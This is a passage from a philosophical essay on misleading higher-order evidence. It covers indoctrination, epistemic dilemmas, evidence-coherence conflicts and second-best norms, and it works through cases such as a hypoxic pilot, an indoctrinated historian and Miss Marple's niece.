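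This distinction suggests a reply to Elga. His two arguments end in the same way but start from different premises. The premise of the sceptical argument is only that some coherent sets of beliefs are unjustified. The premise of the argument about Cohen is that he had at least a 50% chance of going wrong, which is a reason to suspect a mistake and not just a lack of reassurance. So someone could reject the sceptical argument and still think that Cohen should be less confident. DiPaolo and Simpson also think Elga goes wrong here. If Cohen had drawn lots among a hundred universities with incompatible standards, at least 99 of them would have misled him, but by Elga's reasoning he could still stay confident.

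Vavova applies her principle to several versions of Cohen's story. In the real one, as she understands it, he thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, and studying at Oxford didn't change his mind. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one of the two universities has been misleading its students, and he has no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should lose confidence. But suppose Quine had been enormously charismatic and his Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, a bore. Cohen could then reasonably suspect that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charisma, and he could keep his belief.

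In Vavova's last version of the case, everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess his reliability independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, which would leave him nothing to reason with. Vavova concludes that the Good Independent Reason Principle doesn't require him to revise anything. She thinks this is right, because something counts as evidence only given other things you take for granted. However, this means that someone might have to doubt a belief if an influence affected only part of her thinking, but not if it affected all of it.

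### Is indoctrination a special case?

DiPaolo and Simpson object that, on all these accounts, remarks about someone's upbringing only remind her of something else, such as disagreement, fallibility or the need to follow her own standards. Such reminders are mostly redundant, because people usually think they have already considered these things. They are especially useless to someone whose teachers impaired her ability to check her own thinking. A devout woman who hears that clever people reject her religion will probably play down their credentials, as her upbringing taught her to. But if she asks how her school taught her, she may learn something new.

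They define indoctrination mainly by its methods, not by the content of what is taught or the teacher's intentions. They list five typical practices:

- Teachers discourage critical questions.
- They present belief as a matter of loyalty to the group.
- They encourage pupils to trust people who share the belief and distrust those who don't.
- They attach pride to accepting the belief and shame to rejecting it.
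- They repeat it far more than teaching requires.

A school may use only some of these, so indoctrination comes in degrees. Telling a toddler not to touch the stove isn't indoctrination, because it doesn't bypass any capacity for reasoning she already has or stop her from developing one.

DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination, as people actually practise it, is anti-reliable, meaning it produces more false beliefs than true ones. Even people who accept an indoctrinated creed should agree. A Christian who thinks that most indoctrination leads to other religions or to atheism should think that it usually leads to false beliefs. So if she learns that she was indoctrinated too, she has reason, on her own view, to lower her confidence. They compare this with believing a headline and then learning that it came from a satirical newspaper. The headline is probably false, so you should do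 more than just ignore it.

This argument applies more strongly to some beliefs than to others. If five communities of equal size indoctrinate their children in five incompatible creeds, at most a fifth of the children end up with a true creed. But if four of the creeds include belief in a god, and a god exists, four-fifths of the children are right about that. An adult from one of these communities therefore has more reason to doubt her creed's distinctive doctrines than the beliefs it shares with most of the others. DiPaolo and Simpson say that their main conclusion would still hold if indoctrination were merely unreliable, although people would then have to revise their beliefs less.

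They agree with Vavova that you should worry only when you have reason to suspect your judgment, so their view doesn't lead to general scepticism. They think she makes the problem too generic, because indoctrination exploits people's limitations rather than simply resulting from them. This is a good reason to investigate a suspect education in its own right, but it is less clear that the results call for a special rule. Once someone knows how often her school's methods lead to false beliefs, Vavova's principle already implies that she should become less confident.

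### A brainwashed person with coherent standards

Suppose Irena's school had changed her standards instead of making her careless or biased in applying them. It taught her that survivors' testimony always outweighs official records. A rival movement's school taught the opposite, and an official drew lots to decide which children went to which school. In the archive, survivors blame the grain exports in their letters, and ministry officials blame a failed harvest in their records. Irena reads everything carefully and concludes that the government caused the famine, but pupils from the rival school read the same papers just as carefully and conclude that it didn't. Twenty years later, Irena learns what each school taught and how the children were assigned.

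Whether she assessed the evidence correctly depends on how much weight testimony deserves. If it deserves less than she gave it, she isn't entitled to keep her belief even on the steadfast view. If she gave it the right weight, her case is like Aisha's, except that she has no reason to suspect a slip.

On Elga's view, what she has learned gives her no special reason to become less confident. She can conclude that she was lucky in the draw, unless the school's harsh treatment also made her likely to misapply its standards. Schechter would expect her to lose some confidence, because if she has the right standards, the draw makes that a coincidence. If White's suspicion is right, she should pay attention mainly to the rival pupils. How much confidence she should lose then depends on how seriously she should take their disagreement, which White leaves largely open.

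Vavova's principle gives a clearer result. Irena can set aside what she thinks about testimony and records and still reason about lotteries and schools. The two schools contradict each other, and she has no independent reason to think hers was the better one. So she should lower her confidence, perhaps to near 0.5 if nothing else she knows favours either school. DiPaolo and Simpson would reach a similar verdict even if the rival school had never existed, because Irena's teachers used methods that usually produce false beliefs.

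Some of the verdicts change if the school remade all of Irena's standards, including those she uses to judge explanations, lotteries and schools. Elga's view still lets her keep her belief. Schechter's argument may no longer apply, because her new standards may not treat coincidences as a problem, or may include a flattering explanation of why she is right. Vavova's principle requires nothing of her, because she has no independent position from which to assess the school. DiPaolo and Simpson would still want her to doubt what it taught her, but they accept that the most effective indoctrination hides the evidence that it happened. They argue that people have reason to doubt indoctrinated beliefs by their *own* standards, and the school may have changed those too.

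Such a complete conversion is probably rare. DiPaolo and Simpson describe the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who grew up in a deeply racist community where his parents, pastor and teachers taught him falsehoods about black people. After leaving at eighteen, he came to see that these beliefs were false, so his upbringing had evidently left him with enough sound judgment to recognize this. DiPaolo and Simpson recommend similar steps to anyone who suspects that she was indoctrinated, such as spending time in unfamiliar communities, comparing her education with other people's, or going back to her old school to watch how it teaches. For Irena, these steps would be more useful than rereading the archive by the standards her school taught her.

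## Could both answers be right, by different standards?

In *Epistemological Ambivalence*, Williamson describes a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem. Several distinguished colleagues tell her that the proof contains a subtle fallacy, though she can't quite follow their explanations. In fact her proof is valid and their objections are mistaken. Williamson expects her to feel torn, because she can see clearly how the proof works but also has good reason to respect her colleagues' opinion.

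Many philosophers feel torn about Aisha because her readings still seem to support her conclusion, but she also seems at fault for staying 99% confident. Some try to keep both judgments, either by accepting that the requirements of rationality conflict or by assessing her by more than one standard.

Aisha's position is worse than simple bad luck, because a good thinker believes what her evidence supports and also heeds warnings about her thinking, and Aisha seems unable to do both. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, imagines a nurse who is merely unlucky. He has excellent evidence that a bottle contains medicine and gives some to his patient, but someone has secretly replaced the medicine with poison. He does harm, but this doesn't reflect badly on him. Similarly, a false belief based on good but misleading evidence doesn't reflect badly on the person who holds it.

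### Is every response flawed?

As with Amelia and the birthdays, Christensen thinks that losing confidence is Aisha's best response but still a flawed one. He borrows the ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse's idea of a "resolvable dilemma", in which even the least bad option leaves something amiss.

Some philosophers wouldn't call this a dilemma, because they reserve the word for situations with no best option. Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, argues that people can be in situations where whatever they do is epistemically wrong. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* is more sceptical, holding that a conflict between norms must meet further conditions to be a genuine dilemma. Christensen's claim that Aisha's best response is flawed doesn't depend on whether her situation is called a dilemma.

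Smithies objects that if nobody could satisfy all the requirements of rationality, there would be no value in satisfying them all. Christensen replies that rationality comes in degrees, and that a more efficient car is better than a less efficient one even though no car can be perfectly efficient. He also denies that it is unfair to find fault with the best response available. Someone with schizophrenic delusions has irrational beliefs but isn't to blame for them, and Aisha needn't be to blame either.

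One could avoid the conflict by dropping one of the demands. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper argues that even an ideally rational person needn't be certain of every logical truth, because requiring such certainty can conflict with proportioning beliefs to the evidence. If he is right, someone who doubts a sound proof after being warned that their reasoning may be unreliable may have done nothing wrong. Christensen thinks such a view overlooks what is still wrong with beliefs that violate logic.

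Nick Leonard objects instead that Christensen must explain why lowering confidence is best. If rationality requires respecting both logic and higher-order evidence, something has to determine which matters more here. Christensen replies that epistemologists lack formulas for many such comparisons. For example, one scientific theory may be simpler while its rival fits the data better, or a witness may point to one suspect and the forensic evidence to another. Nobody concludes from the lack of a formula that these cases have no best answer.

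That is a fair reply to the demand for a formula. But without an account of "best", Christensen's ranking rests mainly on how clear the verdict seems in examples like Aisha's, and supporters of the steadfast view don't share that verdict.

### Is there a fact about what she should believe?

Leonard instead proposes that it is indeterminate what someone in this position should believe, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, even if we know exactly how much hair he has.

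Leonard and Cariani, in *Normative indeterminacy in the epistemic domain*, develop the idea using a case they adapt from Aleks Knoks. After several meetings with Carl, Sammy has strong evidence that he is rude. She also has strong evidence that she harbours an implicit bias that makes people like Carl seem much ruder than they are. In fact she doesn't have this bias. Three rules apply to her:

- Believe what your evidence supports about Carl.
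- Believe what your evidence supports about your evidence.
- Don't hold a belief that you think your evidence doesn't support.

Sammy can follow any two of these rules but not all three, and each way of breaking one matches a familiar view.

| What Sammy believes | Rule she breaks | Matching view |
|---|---|---|
| Carl is rude, and her evidence doesn't support this | The rule against akrasia | Level-splitting |
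| Carl is rude, with no belief that her evidence fails to support this | The rule about her evidence | Steadfast |
| Her evidence doesn't support that Carl is rude, so she gives up that belief | The rule about Carl | Defeat |

Leonard and Cariani hold that if none of the rules takes priority, Sammy must follow some pair of them, but it is indeterminate which pair, so no pair is determinately permissible. They don't leave the choice to her because, if she were free to choose, she could rationally keep her belief about Carl and then infer that her bias hadn't affected her, which they think no theory of rationality should allow.

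Leonard and Cariani doubt that the details of a case always settle which rule takes priority. Suppose Carl didn't seem sincere when he thanked Sammy for holding a door, didn't return her wave, and never answered her party invitation. Suppose Sammy also knows exactly how often she misjudges people like him. Leonard and Cariani still don't find it obvious which rule should take priority.

If one of the competing rules requires Aisha to be 0.99 confident and the other requires 0.5, the view implies that it is indeterminate which confidence she should have. A compromise such as 0.7 would break both rules, so it would be determinately wrong. This is awkward, because a compromise is a natural response for someone who thinks both considerations have some force.

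Christensen's main objection is that it seems determinately more rational for Aisha to lose confidence than to keep it. Ignoring a warning also seems more irrational the stronger the warning is, and it is unclear how the view can explain this. Leonard and Cariani can partly answer this, because their system lets one rule outrank another in some cases. They could say that when the evidence of hypoxia is strong, the rule about heeding it outranks the others. But they would then need to explain what determines the ranking, as Leonard asked Christensen to do.

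Leonard and Cariani's formal system builds on Knoks's *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, which moves away from treating the requirements of rationality as strict. In their version, a rule counts towards what a person should believe, but other rules can override it. This makes it easier to see how two generally correct principles can conflict, but the verdict in any particular case still depends on how the rules are ranked.

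### Following the evidence and being coherent

Alex Worsnip thinks two kinds of rationality are involved. In *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, he distinguishes substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to your reasons, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. Someone who denies that humans are changing the climate may have consistent beliefs while disregarding decisive evidence. That person would be structurally rational but substantively irrational.

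His main example is Mabel, who is investigating a murder with her great-aunt, the famous detective Miss Marple. The clues don't point to any particular suspect, but Miss Marple, in a rare mistake, tells Mabel that they support believing the vicar did it. Her remark is stronger evidence about what the clues support than about whether the vicar did it, because even a correct reading of the clues could point to the wrong person.

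Some invented figures show how this can create a conflict. Suppose that after the remark Mabel should be 0.9 confident that her evidence supports blaming the vicar, and that he is 90% likely to be guilty if it does and 10% likely if it doesn't. Her credence in his guilt should then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If a claim needs a credence of at least 0.85 to be worth believing, she should believe that her evidence supports blaming the vicar but not believe that he did it, which is incoherent.

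Titelbaum would deny that Mabel can have such misleading evidence, appealing to a priori justification that nothing can defeat. Worsnip finds this appeal wildly implausible. He adds that it wouldn't rule out every conflict, since people can also be misled about what evidence they *have*, which they can't know by reflection alone.

Worsnip once thought there was no answer to what someone like Mabel should do, but he now thinks coherence takes precedence. Mabel can't know that her evidence requires incoherent attitudes. To know this, she would have to know that it doesn't support blaming the vicar, but her evidence supports believing that it does. This gives her an excuse for not following her evidence, but not for being incoherent, since she could recognise incoherence as a fault in any situation.

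His second argument supports a particular way of becoming coherent. Suppose Mabel believes that her evidence requires her to blame the vicar, but she suspends judgment, which is what the evidence in fact supports. She can't be suspending judgment as a proper response to the evidence, because she thinks the evidence rules it out. Worsnip concludes that she should keep her view of the evidence and change her mind about the vicar. Similar reasoning suggests that Aisha should keep her doubts about her calculation and lower her confidence about the fuel. The argument needs some adjustment to cover her case, because Worsnip's requirement applies to people who believe that their evidence doesn't support a claim, and Aisha is only unsure whether hers does.

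Christensen objects that coherence is too easy to achieve. Someone who believes that giant lizards run the world, and that his evidence supports this, could be fully coherent, but it would be strange to call him perfectly rational in any important sense. Worsnip can reply that the man is still substantively irrational. But Silva (2018) argues in *Can Worsnip's strategy solve the puzzle of misleading higher-order apparent evidence?* that separating coherence from substantive rationality doesn't solve the fundamental problem for rationality. If following your total evidence is itself a rational requirement, as Worsnip's later terminology allows, the conflict is still between requirements of rationality.

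His appeal to excuses is also open to challenge. An excuse normally clears someone of blame for doing the wrong thing without making it right. Worsnip needs the further principle that when two requirements conflict and you have an excuse for breaking only one, you ought in some sense to obey the other.

The argument from excuses doesn't cover every conflict between evidence and coherence either. Suppose a historian is 99% confident of each of 500 independent claims in her book. She should be more than 99% confident that at least one is false (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). If her evidence requires her to believe each claim and also to believe that they aren't all true, it requires inconsistent beliefs. She can know all this, so she doesn't have the excuse of ignorance. Worsnip accepts that his solution doesn't seem to work here. The solution suits Aisha's case better, because she can't tell that her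 warning is misleading.

### Standards for people who make mistakes

DiPaolo separates norms for perfect thinkers from norms for fallible ones. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, illustrates this with the example of dividing a restaurant bill. A perfect thinker would waste her time by checking her division, but the rest of us should sometimes check ours. So a norm for fallible thinkers can require something a perfect thinker shouldn't do at all, rather than a milder version of what she should do.

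The idea draws on the theory of the second best. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* summarises this theory as the claim that, in less than ideal circumstances, getting closer to an ideal may make things worse. In Schwarz's example, Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a manuscript. Ideally, he would accept and write the review. If he can't bring himself to write it, he should decline, because accepting and then doing nothing would match the ideal in one respect but leave everyone worse off.

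On this view, a perfect thinker in Aisha's position should stay 0.99 confident, but Aisha should lower her confidence to compensate for the risk that she has miscalculated. Smithies reaches a similar division by giving separate accounts of ideal and ordinary rationality, and Schoenfield does so by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make.

Schwarz is sympathetic but thinks DiPaolo hasn't shown when the second kind of norm applies. DiPaolo says a disposition to make mistakes is enough. But someone may be disposed to break the ideal norm only because he doesn't try to follow it, and then he should presumably try. It is also unclear whether the risk of mistakes has to be real. A person might have strong evidence that she is making mistakes when she can't make any, or be prone to mistakes when she has every reason to think she isn't.

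This matters for Christensen's perfect reasoner, who learns that someone may have drugged her. If the norm applies only to thinkers who really are fallible, she can ignore the news, although she has the same reason for doubt as anyone else. If evidence of fallibility is enough, she should lower her confidence too. The second option seems better, but then the norm also applies to perfect thinkers who have reason to doubt that they are perfect.

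Human limitations can also count against revising a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Schechter's suggestion that people are permitted to stop revising their beliefs once they have done what they can, because their ability to check their own thinking is limited. A norm meant to compensate for weaknesses may also differ from person to person. Horowitz raises this worry about Schoenfield's plans, and adds that the best plan for a weak reasoner might include eating a sandwich before doing anything difficult, which does not seem to be a norm of rational belief.

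### A good belief from a bad disposition

Lasonen-Aarnio's distinction between a rational belief and a reasonable believer also gives two verdicts. If Aisha stays confident, her belief fits her evidence, but she shows a bad disposition. The encyclopedia compares this to how a good rule can occasionally have a bad result and a bad rule can occasionally have a good one.

Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't count this fault against Aisha's belief, unlike philosophers who think Aisha can no longer base it properly on her readings. Her view explains why an observer might approve of the belief and disapprove of Aisha, but it is hard for Aisha to use. If Aisha kept her credence at 0.99, she would show a good tendency to rely on sound calculations and a bad tendency to ignore warnings, so we need a reason to judge her by the second. If we do, she would avoid criticism by lowering her confidence, but on this view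 her new credence wouldn't fit her evidence. To tell Aisha which to do, Lasonen-Aarnio would have to say whether the assessment of the belief or of the person matters more to someone deciding what to believe.

### Reopening the question

In *Unfinished Business* (2025), Julia Staffel distinguishes terminal attitudes, which people form as the conclusions of their reasoning, from transitional attitudes, which they hold while they are still working something out. A detective halfway through a case file may think the gardener is probably guilty. This is a transitional attitude, and she shouldn't yet arrest him on the strength of it. Once she has weighed all the evidence and settled on an answer, she can act on it and rely on it in further reasoning.

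Staffel applies this to misleading higher-order evidence in her "unmooring view". When someone learns that she may have reasoned badly, her attitude is no longer justified as a conclusion, but it can still be justified as a transitional attitude. Aisha may still think that her calculation points to enough fuel, and even keep a high credence for now that there is enough, but she has to treat the question as open again.

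So someone who has just learned of a bias should first change what she uses the belief for. Suppose a manager ranks two job candidates and then learns that she tends to underrate women's applications. Before deciding how much the bias affected her ranking, she can treat it as a draft, stop relying on it to make an offer, and reassess the applications with the names removed. Irena can treat her conclusion about the famine the same way while an outside historian reads the archive.

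Staffel's proposal differs from Steglich-Petersen's, on which doubts about your reasoning can make it easier for new evidence to shift a credence. On Staffel's view, the news changes the role an attitude may play, whether or not the attitude becomes easier to shift. This view also fits the feeling that Aisha still has good evidence but isn't entitled to rely on the conclusion she drew from it.

But people can't always go on reasoning. Aisha may have to decide within minutes whether to turn back, and repeating the calculation won't help much if she is still short of oxygen. If she shouldn't rely on her credence of 0.99, she needs another to act on. She could base it on the fact that pilots at this altitude are right half the time, which would make her 0.5 confident. The unmooring view would then lead to the same credence as the defeat view whenever she had to settle the question but couldn't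 check her work. The two views differ more when she has time to check.

### One question or two?

These distinctions may suggest that the original question was ambiguous. The answer to "Should Aisha lower her confidence?" could be no if the question is whether her evidence supports a lower credence, but yes if it is whether a sensible person in her position would have a lower credence. If so, philosophers who give different answers may be answering different questions.

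Sometimes it is reasonable to conclude only that each answer is right by its own standard. Christensen discusses a case from Robert Nozick in which a mother has excellent evidence that her son committed a terrible crime, but would be emotionally destroyed if she believed it. Her wellbeing gives her a reason to believe he is innocent, but this reason is so different in kind from her evidence that there may be no single answer to what she should believe.

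In Aisha's case, by contrast, both standards bear on whether to trust a conclusion about her fuel, and she can't have a credence of 0.99 and 0.5 in it at once. If she is told that one standard favours each credence, she can still sensibly ask which standard to follow. Christensen answers that lowering confidence is best, Worsnip that coherence takes precedence, and Leonard that there may be no fact about which to follow. A view that only separates two kinds of assessment doesn't answer her question.

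For someone deciding what to believe now, the standard that takes account of the warning has a clear advantage. Aisha knows her altitude and how pilots perform at it, and she can use this information without trusting the calculation in doubt. To follow the instruction "be as confident as your readings support", she has to rely on that calculation or another made with the same brain.

But a standard can be correct without being useful as advice. Christensen himself doubts that principles of rationality have to guide people, and cites Nomy Arpaly's distinction between an instruction manual for acting rationally and a theory of when people are acting rationally. So a supporter of the steadfast view can accept the advice for pilots and still deny that it settles what is rational to believe.

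The two standards can also be useful at different times. Once Aisha has put on an oxygen mask and redone the calculation, she can say that her readings supported her first answer. She can say this without thinking she should have trusted that answer before she had the mask.
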